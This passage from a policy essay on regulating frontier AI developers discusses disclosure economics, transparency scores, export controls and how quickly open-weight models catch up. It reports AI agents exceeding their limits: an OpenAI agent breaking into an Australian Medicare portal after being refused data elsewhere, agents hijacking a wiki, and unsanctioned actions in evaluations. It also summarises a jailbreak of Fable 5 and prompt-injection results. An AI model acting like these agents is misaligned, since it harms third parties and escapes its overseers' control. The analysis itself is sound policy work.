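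"Only developers" is too strong for some of this information. A cloud company may host the model, a contractor may run the tests, a victim has its own server logs, and employees know a great deal. Bommasani and colleagues recommend legal protection for whistleblowers and outside testers because both can reveal things that developers don't publish. But the argument still holds if developers can supply these facts far more easily than anyone else.

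### Why a developer might disclose without a law

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that companies might voluntarily disclose even bad news because silence would look worse.

Suppose every developer measures how well its model resists jailbreaks and gets a score from 0 to 100, with all scores equally likely. Deployers can verify any score a developer publishes, and they pay more for a safer model. If nobody published, deployers would assume that each model scored the average, 50. Every developer above 50 would then gain by publishing. Deployers would realise that the silent developers were all below 50 and assume their models scored 25, so those above 25 would publish too. The assumed score would fall to 12.5 and keep falling until every developer except the worst had a reason to publish. Economists call this unravelling, and where it works,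 the law only has to forbid lying.

Unravelling stops early if disclosure is costly. If publishing costs a developer as much as losing *c* points would, a developer with score *t* is indifferent when

t − c = t/2,

because t/2 is the average score of everyone below it. The cut-off is therefore 2*c*. At a cost of 10 points, developers that score below 20 stay silent, and at 30 points everyone below 60 does. Writing the report is the smallest part of a frontier developer's cost. Details of training methods help its competitors, details of a safeguard failure can help attackers, and an honest account of an incident may bring lawsuits.

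Silence is also hard to interpret when a developer may have nothing to disclose. Suppose publishing is free but half of the developers never ran the test. Their models average 50, which raises the average of the silent group, so a developer with a poor result can hide among them. The cut-off is then about 41:

(0.5 × 50 + 0.207 × 20.7) / 0.707 ≈ 41.

Here 0.207 is the share of all developers that tested, scored below the cut-off and stayed silent, and 20.7 is their average score. Silence reveals less about incidents than about test scores, because a company that has had no incidents normally says nothing about them.

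The argument fails if nobody can check the scores. A developer that scored 10 can claim 95, so deployers learn nothing from any developer's claim. Wan and colleagues found that companies publish many evaluations but often say little about their methods and give too little detail for outsiders to reproduce the results.

The example also assumes that deployers care about the score. They have good reason to care whether a model invents facts, because their own customers will complain if it does. But a company that buys a coding assistant loses almost nothing if the same model helps a stranger make a weapon, so it has little reason to pay more to a developer that is open about that risk. Developers therefore have the weakest market incentive to disclose risks whose harm would fall mostly on outsiders.

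### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best available measure of how much developers disclose. Its third edition (Wan et al., 2025) has 100 indicators, and a company gets a point for each one on which it discloses enough information. The indicators cover the resources used to build a model (34), the model and its release (30), and its use and effects after release (36).

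Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to submit reports. The researchers compiled reports on six others from public documents, partly using an AI agent whose findings they checked. Two people independently scored each company on each indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

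The final average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78, with IBM scoring 95. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36, while Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. Companies disclosed least about how they built their models, averaging 9.2 points out of 34. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each got three or fewer.

The average had been 58 in 2024. The fall, which people often cite, is poor evidence that companies have become more secretive, because the researchers made the standard stricter and kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged. Other changes are better signs of a decline in transparency. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report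 also fell, from 74% to 30%.

The Index also covers matters such as water use and organisation charts, so a low score does not mean that a company is hiding a danger. But the pattern fits the theory of unravelling fairly well. The three most transparent companies mainly sell to other businesses, which can ask questions before they buy. The five large developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one. If so, market pressure produces only limited disclosure. Wan and colleagues do not expect it to produce more on many of the most opaque topics.

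### The Medicare case

In an incident in Australia, the government needed information that a developer had. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs most of the dates from documents the government released in November 2026.

On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency and turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It broke into the portal and retrieved public and non-public files. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion during a review of past test and training runs.

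OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September. It emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and agency staff saw the message the next day during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September.

OpenAI therefore took 54 days to find the intrusion and another 29 to report it, 83 in total. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* counts one more because it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI attributed the 29-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Checking the facts was sensible, but OpenAI could have sent a short provisional warning first. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do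 better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have responded better.

The damage appears to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Services Australia rated the impact as low. But the portal remained vulnerable for almost three months, and an attacker could have found the same weakness.

The case supports the information argument only in part. The break-in happened on Services Australia's own server, so the agency could in principle have detected it. Its logs probably would not have shown that the intruder was an AI agent in an OpenAI test, or that the same agent had just tried another health agency. OpenAI had records of all this but did not notice for the first 54 days. A law requiring notice within three days of discovery would have cut the total delay from 83 days to 57. To cut it much further, OpenAI would have had to monitor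 its agents better.

A government also could not easily check what a developer told it afterwards. Anthropic told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that a review of its own transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). That may well be true, but the committee had little evidence for it beyond Anthropic's word.

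### Voluntary incident reports

OpenAI did start reporting some incidents although no law required it to. On 16 September, six days after it emailed Services Australia, it released six reports of unexpected behaviour by its models, along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag an incident, and OpenAI's safety and alignment teams then decide whether to publish it. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no fixed timetable, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*.

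A known schedule helps because if a company reliably published every incident within 12 days, a month without reports would be evidence of a month without incidents. But OpenAI set no deadline for publishing cases that affect third parties. According to Tom's Hardware, this would explain why the Medicare intrusion was missing from the first six reports, although OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice in such cases as soon as possible. There are security reasons to delay publication while a victim fixes a weakness, but they don't explain why OpenAI took 29 days to tell the victim.

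The framework also came after public pressure. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that company officials knew but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI said the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The company acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties had made them public. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported incidents months late, according to The Indian Express.

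The six reports still have value. OpenAI published embarrassing cases in detail and asked for industry-wide standards. Disclosure can also prompt other companies to look for similar problems, as OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face intrusion prompted Anthropic to do. But a company that can choose when to disclose has little reason to consider this benefit, because most of it goes to competitors and the public.

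### What outsiders can learn

Outsiders can learn some things about a model without the developer's help, because anyone can test it once it is on sale. In December 2026 the AI safety startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker covering 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against an open-weight model from Nvidia. A deployer can use these results to choose between models without seeing any developer's internal files.

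Outsiders can learn more with a developer's cooperation, as AISI did in its pre-release test of GPT-6 Astra. In July 2026 AISI also reported 19 unsanctioned (unauthorised) actions across 122 runs. That is about one for every six runs, though a single run can contain more than one. Finding behaviour that common does not require a developer's enormous archive.

Rare behaviour does. Claude broke into real systems in about one run in 23,500. If an outside team makes 122 runs, its chance of seeing something that rare even once is

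1 − (1 − 1/23,500)^122 ≈ 0.5%.

The developer has the records to find this information, provided it looks. Outsiders also need the developer's consent to get access, unless a law requires the developer to grant it. Successful outside testing is therefore an argument for making developers grant access as well as publish reports. It undermines the claim that outsiders can't understand these models, but not the claim that they need the developer's help.

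### What developers do not know

A developer's tests can become too easy, as AISI's Zero Energy range did for GPT-6.2 Astra. A model that passes every time has at least the skill the test requires, but the test can't show how much more it has. The developer can report the scores honestly and still be unable to tell a regulator how capable the model is.

Developers know less about how other people use their models than about what the models can do. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, distinguishes knowledge of a model's capabilities from knowledge of a particular action. Developers are usually the first to see a jump in capability or signs that a model could help with biological or cyber misuse. The deployer knows the circumstances that make a particular action acceptable.

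In one of Wang's examples, an agent changes a setting in a company's live computer systems, perhaps in a service that handles payments. The developer sees only the command, while the company knows whether payments depend on the service, whether changes are allowed at that hour, who has to approve them and how easy they are to reverse. The same command could be routine at one bank and stop customers' payments at another, and the developer could not learn which through testing.

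Wang concludes from this that developers should have strong authority over releasing dangerous capabilities, while deployers should have the final say over what agents do inside their organisations. The division is sensible, but the supporting analysis is not neutral. Wang works at a company, promotes a control system from Wang's own earlier work, and chose the criteria that favour deployers. Wang also treats the falling Transparency Index as a reason not to give developers more authority. The low level of disclosure is a better reason than the fall, much of which may come from the stricter indicators.

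Developers and deployers know different things, which limits what a disclosure law for developers can achieve. A regulator that heard only from developers would learn about capabilities, test results and suspicious accounts, but not whether a hospital's AI assistant had harmed a patient. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system for reporting harms after release, and deployers would have to contribute to it. Wan and colleagues' scoring allows for similar gaps earlier in the supply chain. A developer can get a point by stating that it lacks a fact, such as how much energy its cloud provider used, and naming the company that has it.

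### From disclosure to other duties

The information argument gives a good reason to make developers disclose what they know, but not to make them publish everything. Deployers can use a summary of test results, but a precise description of an unfixed safeguard failure would also help attackers, so the developer should first give it to a regulator and to anyone who needs to act on it.

A duty to disclose also works badly without a duty to test models and monitor agents, because a developer could avoid having unfavorable findings to disclose by not testing. Testing and monitoring are conduct duties, so the information argument supports some conduct duties, though only those that produce information.

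To justify other conduct duties, supporters have to show that a precaution's benefits outweigh its burdens, that the developer wouldn't take it anyway, and that a warning would not be enough. In the Medicare case a prompt warning might have been enough, since Services Australia took the portal offline on the day it confirmed the weakness. A warning that a model's safeguards have failed is much less useful to the potential victims of a biological weapon, who can do little with it. Lawmakers therefore have more reason in that case to require better safeguards, or a delay until the developer has them.

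To justify making developers pay for a harm, someone also has to show that the model contributed to it, and that the developer could have prevented it at lower cost than the deployer or the user, or is for some other reason the right party to bear the loss. The information gap provides some support for liability, because a developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to act on what it knows, even if it never tells a regulator. But a victim who doesn't know that a model was involved won't sue its developer. Liability also raises the cost of disclosure, since an incident report can become evidence in court, and in the model of voluntary disclosure, a higher cost means that more companies stay silent. A government that wants developers to pay for harm therefore can't rely on them to volunteer the evidence.

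## Why a few developers can serve as a regulatory chokepoint

A government that wants developers to test, disclose or secure anything must be able to find them and make them comply. The chokepoint argument claims that this is easier with developers than with the thousands of companies that build on their models. A chokepoint is a stage in a supply chain that meets four conditions:

1. Few actors operate at that stage.
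2. Most later activity depends on them.
3. A regulator can identify them.
4. The law can reach them.

A few developers can serve as a regulatory chokepoint only if others depend on them and the regulator can enforce its orders against them. Supervising ten companies is easy but achieves little if nobody depends on them. Even a company that everybody depends on may be out of reach if it operates from a country that ignores the regulator's orders.

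### Developers as gatekeepers

Reinier Kraakman, in *Gatekeepers* (1986), asked when the law should require a third party to prevent someone else's wrongdoing by refusing to cooperate. An accountant, for example, can stop a fraudulent share offering by refusing to approve the company's books. Kraakman gave four conditions for this strategy to be worthwhile, and frontier AI developers meet some of them better than others.

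Under gatekeeper theory, the wrongdoing must be serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoers must be too weak to deter it. Terrorists who want a biological weapon and hackers who work for a foreign state fit these conditions well. An employer that discriminates against job applicants does not, because the applicants can sue it. The theory therefore gives little reason to make developers police hiring.

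Imposing obligations on a gatekeeper also makes sense only if it lacks enough reason of its own to act, and developers vary in this. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards before it released its Fable 5 model, and deliberately blocked many harmless cybersecurity requests. But a competitor could attract frustrated customers by blocking less, so one company's caution does not show that others will be cautious.

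Developers do worst on Kraakman's third condition, which is that gatekeepers can and will reliably stop the wrongdoing, whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has. Just as a dishonest company can look for a more lenient accountant, a hacker whom one developer refuses can try another, or run an open-weight model that nobody monitors. Developers can therefore act as effective gatekeepers only for abilities that no unguarded model offers.

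Finally, legal rules must be able to make gatekeepers detect wrongdoing without an unreasonable burden. A developer that hosts its own model can screen requests automatically, so users bear much of the burden. Anthropic required customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). This is a real loss of privacy, but a tolerable one if the screening prevents a catastrophe.

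Kraakman's theory covers only misuse by other people. When a developer's own test agents break into another company, the developer is the source of the harm, so the case for regulating it does not depend on Kraakman's conditions.

### How many developers there are

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with more than 10^25 operations. They came from only 12 developers, of which seven were American, three Chinese, one French and one Saudi. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had made 19 of the 33. Epoch estimated that only two models, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, exceeded 10^26 operations, though it gave no figure for several others.

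The number of companies to supervise could grow much more slowly than the number of models that pass these thresholds, because one developer can train many models. Legislators could also use a relative threshold, covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far. This would add a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year, according to the median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025).

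Outsiders can identify frontier developers more easily than they can classify their models. Epoch had to infer many of its training compute figures from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimates that training Claude Opus 4 took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, so an outsider can't tell whether the model crossed the American threshold of 10^26. But Anthropic is clearly a frontier developer, and it knows the true figure.

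More recent evidence also points to a small group of developers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists the largest frontier developers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI). All five are American or have American owners. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, although revenue is a poor guide to how capable a company's models are.

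California, New York and Illinois define the large developers they cover by compute and revenue instead of naming them, so we can only infer how many there are. The five companies on Epoch's list probably all qualify. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia easily have the revenue, so they qualify if they have trained a model with enough compute. This is consistent with Ball and Ramakrishnan's estimate that five to ten American firms produce frontier systems. Illinois should eventually have an exact count for the state because of its registration requirement.

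### How much depends on them

It is unclear whether most AI activity passes through these companies. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI accounted for 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Cloud companies that run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models may account for up to another 5%, and the frontier laboratories at Google and Meta for about 15%, bringing the total to between 35% and 50%. Much of the rest goes to other work, such as the recommender systems that choose what people see on social media.

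The argument requires only that people who want frontier capabilities have to get them from a frontier developer, which is a narrower kind of dependence. The evidence for this is better, since outside companies build these models into their own software. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned of interruptions to coding tools, sales platforms and other products that used them. Customers could still use Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, or switch to another company. Products therefore depend more on frontier developers as a group than on any single model.

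### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

That withdrawal followed an order from the US Commerce Department, which makes it a useful test of whether the law can reach a developer.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

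The government learned of this, and on 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic could not immediately and reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

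Lutnick cited two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Commerce's export regulations also let it privately tell a company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China or Russia. According to Just Security, Commerce has used such notices fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Greenberg Traurig knows of no earlier case in which the United States used export controls against a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

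Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). On 26 June Commerce let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for future models. Commerce can reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

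With one letter to one company, the government ended access to two models around the world. It could not have done this by writing to individual users. The government did not always need an order. That month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request.

The legal basis was much weaker. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user of a hosted model sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the weights or source code. Commerce had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Commerce could reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. But the export rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though skilled engineers can reconstruct the source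 code from it. By analogy, the mere possibility of copying a model would not make access to it an export. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

Commerce has since claimed more power over remote access to chips, but not to models. Its November rule restricts how data centres provide computing power to Chinese companies, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as an apparent expansion of the department's authority. The same rule removed a control on the weights of highly advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A statute expressly covering access to frontier models would be a sounder basis for such orders than either power Lutnick cited.

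The June order was also an easy test, because Anthropic is an American company and obeyed immediately. Other governments have different means of control. The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based (Osborne Clarke, 2026). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could be fined up to 600 million. A company with no sales or assets in Europe would have less to fear. Britain is in a weaker position. Ritchie and colleagues note that it has neither the United States' direct influence over the industry nor the EU's power to shape markets.

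### Cheap enforcement does not make a rule useful

Low cost alone does not justify a rule that supervises a few developers. If supervision costs 2 million dollars a year per company, supervising ten developers costs 20 million a year, compared with 20 billion for 10,000 deployers. Even the 20 million would be wasted if the rule prevented no harm.

The June order may have prevented very little. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, an attacker who wanted only what Amazon's researchers had obtained could have used another model. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and Commerce may have worried about more than this one technique.

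Supporters can reply that attackers' ability to switch models is a reason to cover all frontier developers with the same rule. For example, an attacker might have a 30% chance of success with the best model, 25% with its nearest competitor and 5% with the best model that would stay unguarded. Perfect safeguards on the best model alone would reduce the attacker's chance by only five percentage points, because he would switch to the competitor. Perfect safeguards on both would reduce it by 25 points. Covering all frontier developers is feasible because there are few of them, but the benefit depends on how capable the remaining unguarded models are.

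### Entrenching the incumbents

Fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies. A safety programme that costs 10 million dollars a year would take 0.05% of revenue at a company with 20 billion dollars in annual revenue, and 10% at a company with 100 million. If every developer had to run such a programme, the largest developers might welcome the rule because it would keep competitors out.

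A threshold can prevent most of this. Under the American states' $500 million revenue test, the same programme would cost a newly covered company at most 2% of its revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a high threshold for research spending would likewise spare start-ups and reduce the pressure towards market concentration. It would also cover well-funded laboratories that a revenue test misses because they have little revenue.

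Thresholds do not prevent incumbents from shaping the rules. After the June order, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. A shared scale would be useful, since the dispute was partly about how serious one jailbreak was. But these companies could write a standard that suits their own products, so smaller developers and independent researchers should have a say before any government adopts it.

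Governments can also entrench companies further down the supply chain. When Commerce allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 four days before it lifted the controls, they gained an advantage over everyone still waiting. That advantage was too brief to matter much, but a permanent list of trusted partners could entrench the companies on it.

### Capturing the regulator

An agency is "captured" when it comes to serve the industry it oversees. This is a particular danger when the industry consists of a few powerful companies, because each has a large stake in every rule and they can easily coordinate their lobbying. The agency's specialists may also hope to work for one of them later.

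The regulator may also need the companies' help. Anthropic has promised to assign technical staff to work alongside government evaluators and provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. This should improve the tests, but an agency that relies on a developer's computers has a reason not to offend that developer. Legislators could reduce this problem by paying for the agency's own computers and requiring it to publish its methods.

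Commerce had just taken Anthropic's newest products off the market, so the June order is poor evidence that Anthropic had captured the department. But the order does illustrate how easily officials can treat companies differently when there are only a few. Members of Congress questioned Jeffrey Kessler, the head of Commerce's export control bureau, about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House before Lutnick sent the letter. Amazon hosts Anthropic's models and also develops its own. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report, but said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He also said that no other department had reviewed the order and that the law did not require such a review.

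Officials could use the same power to punish a company. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company sought limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. One court permanently blocked a related designation of Anthropic as a security risk, while an appeals court upheld another. Commerce acted through a private letter and did not explain its evidence, so outsiders had little way to rule out that the export order was retaliation, though these events do not show that it was. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would make both favouritism and retaliation harder.

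## How long the chokepoint will last

A law passed now may stay in force for decades, so it matters whether developers will still be a chokepoint later. That could change if the best models no longer come from only a few companies, or if others gain a dangerous capability that only those companies had. Suppose that in 2030 only five companies can build the best models, but anyone can download one that matches GPT-6 Astra. By supervising those five companies, a regulator could still inspect new capabilities before they spread, but it could no longer keep Astra's hacking capabilities from criminals.

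### Wider access and a moving frontier

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how capabilities can spread while the same companies stay ahead. In their model, money buys computing operations and operations produce performance:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment)).

Here f_h converts dollars into operations and improves as chips get cheaper, while f_a converts operations into performance and improves as training methods get better. Either improvement makes a given level of performance cheaper, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and increases the performance a given budget can buy, which they call the performance effect.

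Suppose a capability requires training that would cost $1 billion at today's efficiency, and efficiency triples every year. A leading developer that spends $400 million per model reaches the capability after one year, a company that spends $40 million after three, and a research group with $100,000 after nine. But after three years, the leader's $400 million buys training that would cost $10.8 billion today, so the leader may have capabilities that nobody else has.

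Leaders can extend their advantage by spending more. Pilz and colleagues write that GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and that GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. They expect large investors to encounter most dangerous capabilities first and smaller ones to reproduce them later.

The leader's advantage matters less when a task has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model adds almost nothing. Something similar may apply to crime. A thief who wants to break into a poorly protected clinic needs only a model good enough for that clinic. A far better model doesn't help the clinic unless somebody uses it for defence.

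Some dangerous capabilities may also bypass the chokepoint. Training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations, a millionth of the American threshold for a frontier model. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar specialised tools could help people develop biological weapons.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure how fast capabilities spread by finding how long ago a closed model first performed as well as the best open-weight model does now. Epoch AI does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of the ECI for cyber skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses the institute's own tests, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses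 an index from the company Artificial Analysis.

| Source | Ability | Period or models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| AISI | Cyber | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
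| AISI | Cyber | DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, from spring 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3, in October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch's figure depends heavily on what counts as catching up. For each day, its researchers find the best open-weight model and the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, they resample the benchmark results many times and count an open model as caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of the samples, which is a generous test. If they required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag in 2026 would be six months instead of four. That two-month difference is larger than the apparent growth in the lag from three months to four.

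AISI gets a range because it uses two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. On the simulated company network, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. AISI can't tell whether the model stopped because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

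Raschka measures the lag on a single day, and it grows until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although the model had not changed. Epoch avoids this effect by averaging over many days.

An overall lag also hides large differences between skills. In July 2026, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model. (CAISI is the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.) Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, about three months after Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. But when asked to exploit 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome. The best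 closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

By November the gap had narrowed on at least one test. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which summarises a WIRED report, describes two simulated break-ins run by the evaluation company Vals. A DeepSeek open-weight model met 73% of the objectives, and an OpenAI model available only to approved customers met 81%. In the harder simulation, the DeepSeek model met 21 of 31 objectives and the OpenAI model met 27.

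Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving scores on public ones. Leading companies also don't always release their best models, so the true frontier may be further ahead.

All of these figures measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, the time until the follower reaches the leader's present level. The two can differ a lot. In June 2026 GLM-5.2 matched closed models from February on AISI's short tasks, a gap of four months, but matching the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April could take longer than that.

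### How fast training gets cheaper

A separate line of research estimates how quickly better methods reduce the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Published estimates range from about threefold to about 60-fold a year. If a capability costs $100 million to train today and the yearly gain is *r*, its cost after *t* years is

$100 million / r^t.

| Yearly gain | Cost after one year | Cost after three years |
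|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $33 million | $3.7 million |
| 6-fold | $17 million | $0.46 million |
| 16-fold | $6.3 million | $24,000 |
| 60-fold | $1.7 million | $460 |

At threefold, a company or a well-funded criminal group could afford the capability after three years. At 16-fold, many individuals could too. The 16-fold result is hard to believe for any broad capability, so the highest estimates probably can't be extended over several years.

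The estimates differ partly because researchers hold different measures of performance fixed. Some use a narrow measure, such as how accurately a model classifies images or predicts text. Pilz and colleagues cite a study of image classification in which the required computing halved every nine months, or fell 2.5-fold a year. Other researchers compare the first model to reach a benchmark score with a later model that reached it using much less computing, which can give far higher rates of decline.

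Two pairs of models from Epoch AI's data show how sensitive the second method is to the choice of models. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations. DeepSeek-V3 beat its score 21 months later with 3.3 × 10^24, an efficiency gain of at least 2.8-fold a year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took an estimated 3.3 × 10^25 operations, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 matched it three months later with 4 × 10^24. That eightfold reduction would amount to about 4,000-fold a year if it continued, which it obviously would not. The leader may have used more computing than it needed, the follower could learn from the leader, and a short interval magnifies any error in the estimates.

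The cost example does not account for cheaper chips, which would reduce the cost further. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years. At that rate, the $3.7 million would fall to about $1.3 million.

It also leaves out much of what a newcomer would have to pay for, including suitable data, people who know how to run a large training job, and experiments to find out which methods work. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), AI companies spend most of their computing budget on experiments, and even MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), two Chinese companies that can copy others' ideas, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. The $3.7 million is therefore closer to the cost of repeating a known training recipe than to the cost of becoming a competent developer.

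### Distillation and copied ideas

Cheaper training does not fully explain why open models are only a few months behind. Epoch AI describes many Chinese and open-model companies as having about a tenth of the computing that frontier companies have. Suppose performance depends only on the amount of computing and the quality of the methods, everyone has the same methods, and the leader has *k* times as much computing as the follower. If more computing and better methods together multiply everyone's effective computing by *G* each year, the lag in years is

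ln k / ln G.

Pilz and colleagues cite a study in which the computing used for the largest models doubled every six months, or grew fourfold a year. If better methods add a threefold gain each year, *G* is 12, and a tenfold disadvantage in computing means a lag of 11 months. Even if the yearly gain from better methods were 60-fold, the lag would be five months. Epoch measured a lag of four months. Its generous test of catching up could explain the shorter lag, but followers may also be getting help from the leaders.

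Distillation is one source of help for companies behind the frontier. In AI policy, the term usually means training one model on another's outputs. A company sends a frontier model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. It gets some of the benefit of the frontier model's expensive training without access to the weights. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude.

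Distillation doesn't take much data. Epoch AI notes that about four billion tokens were enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability to smaller models, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. The results depend on the size of the model being trained. On a set of hard science questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

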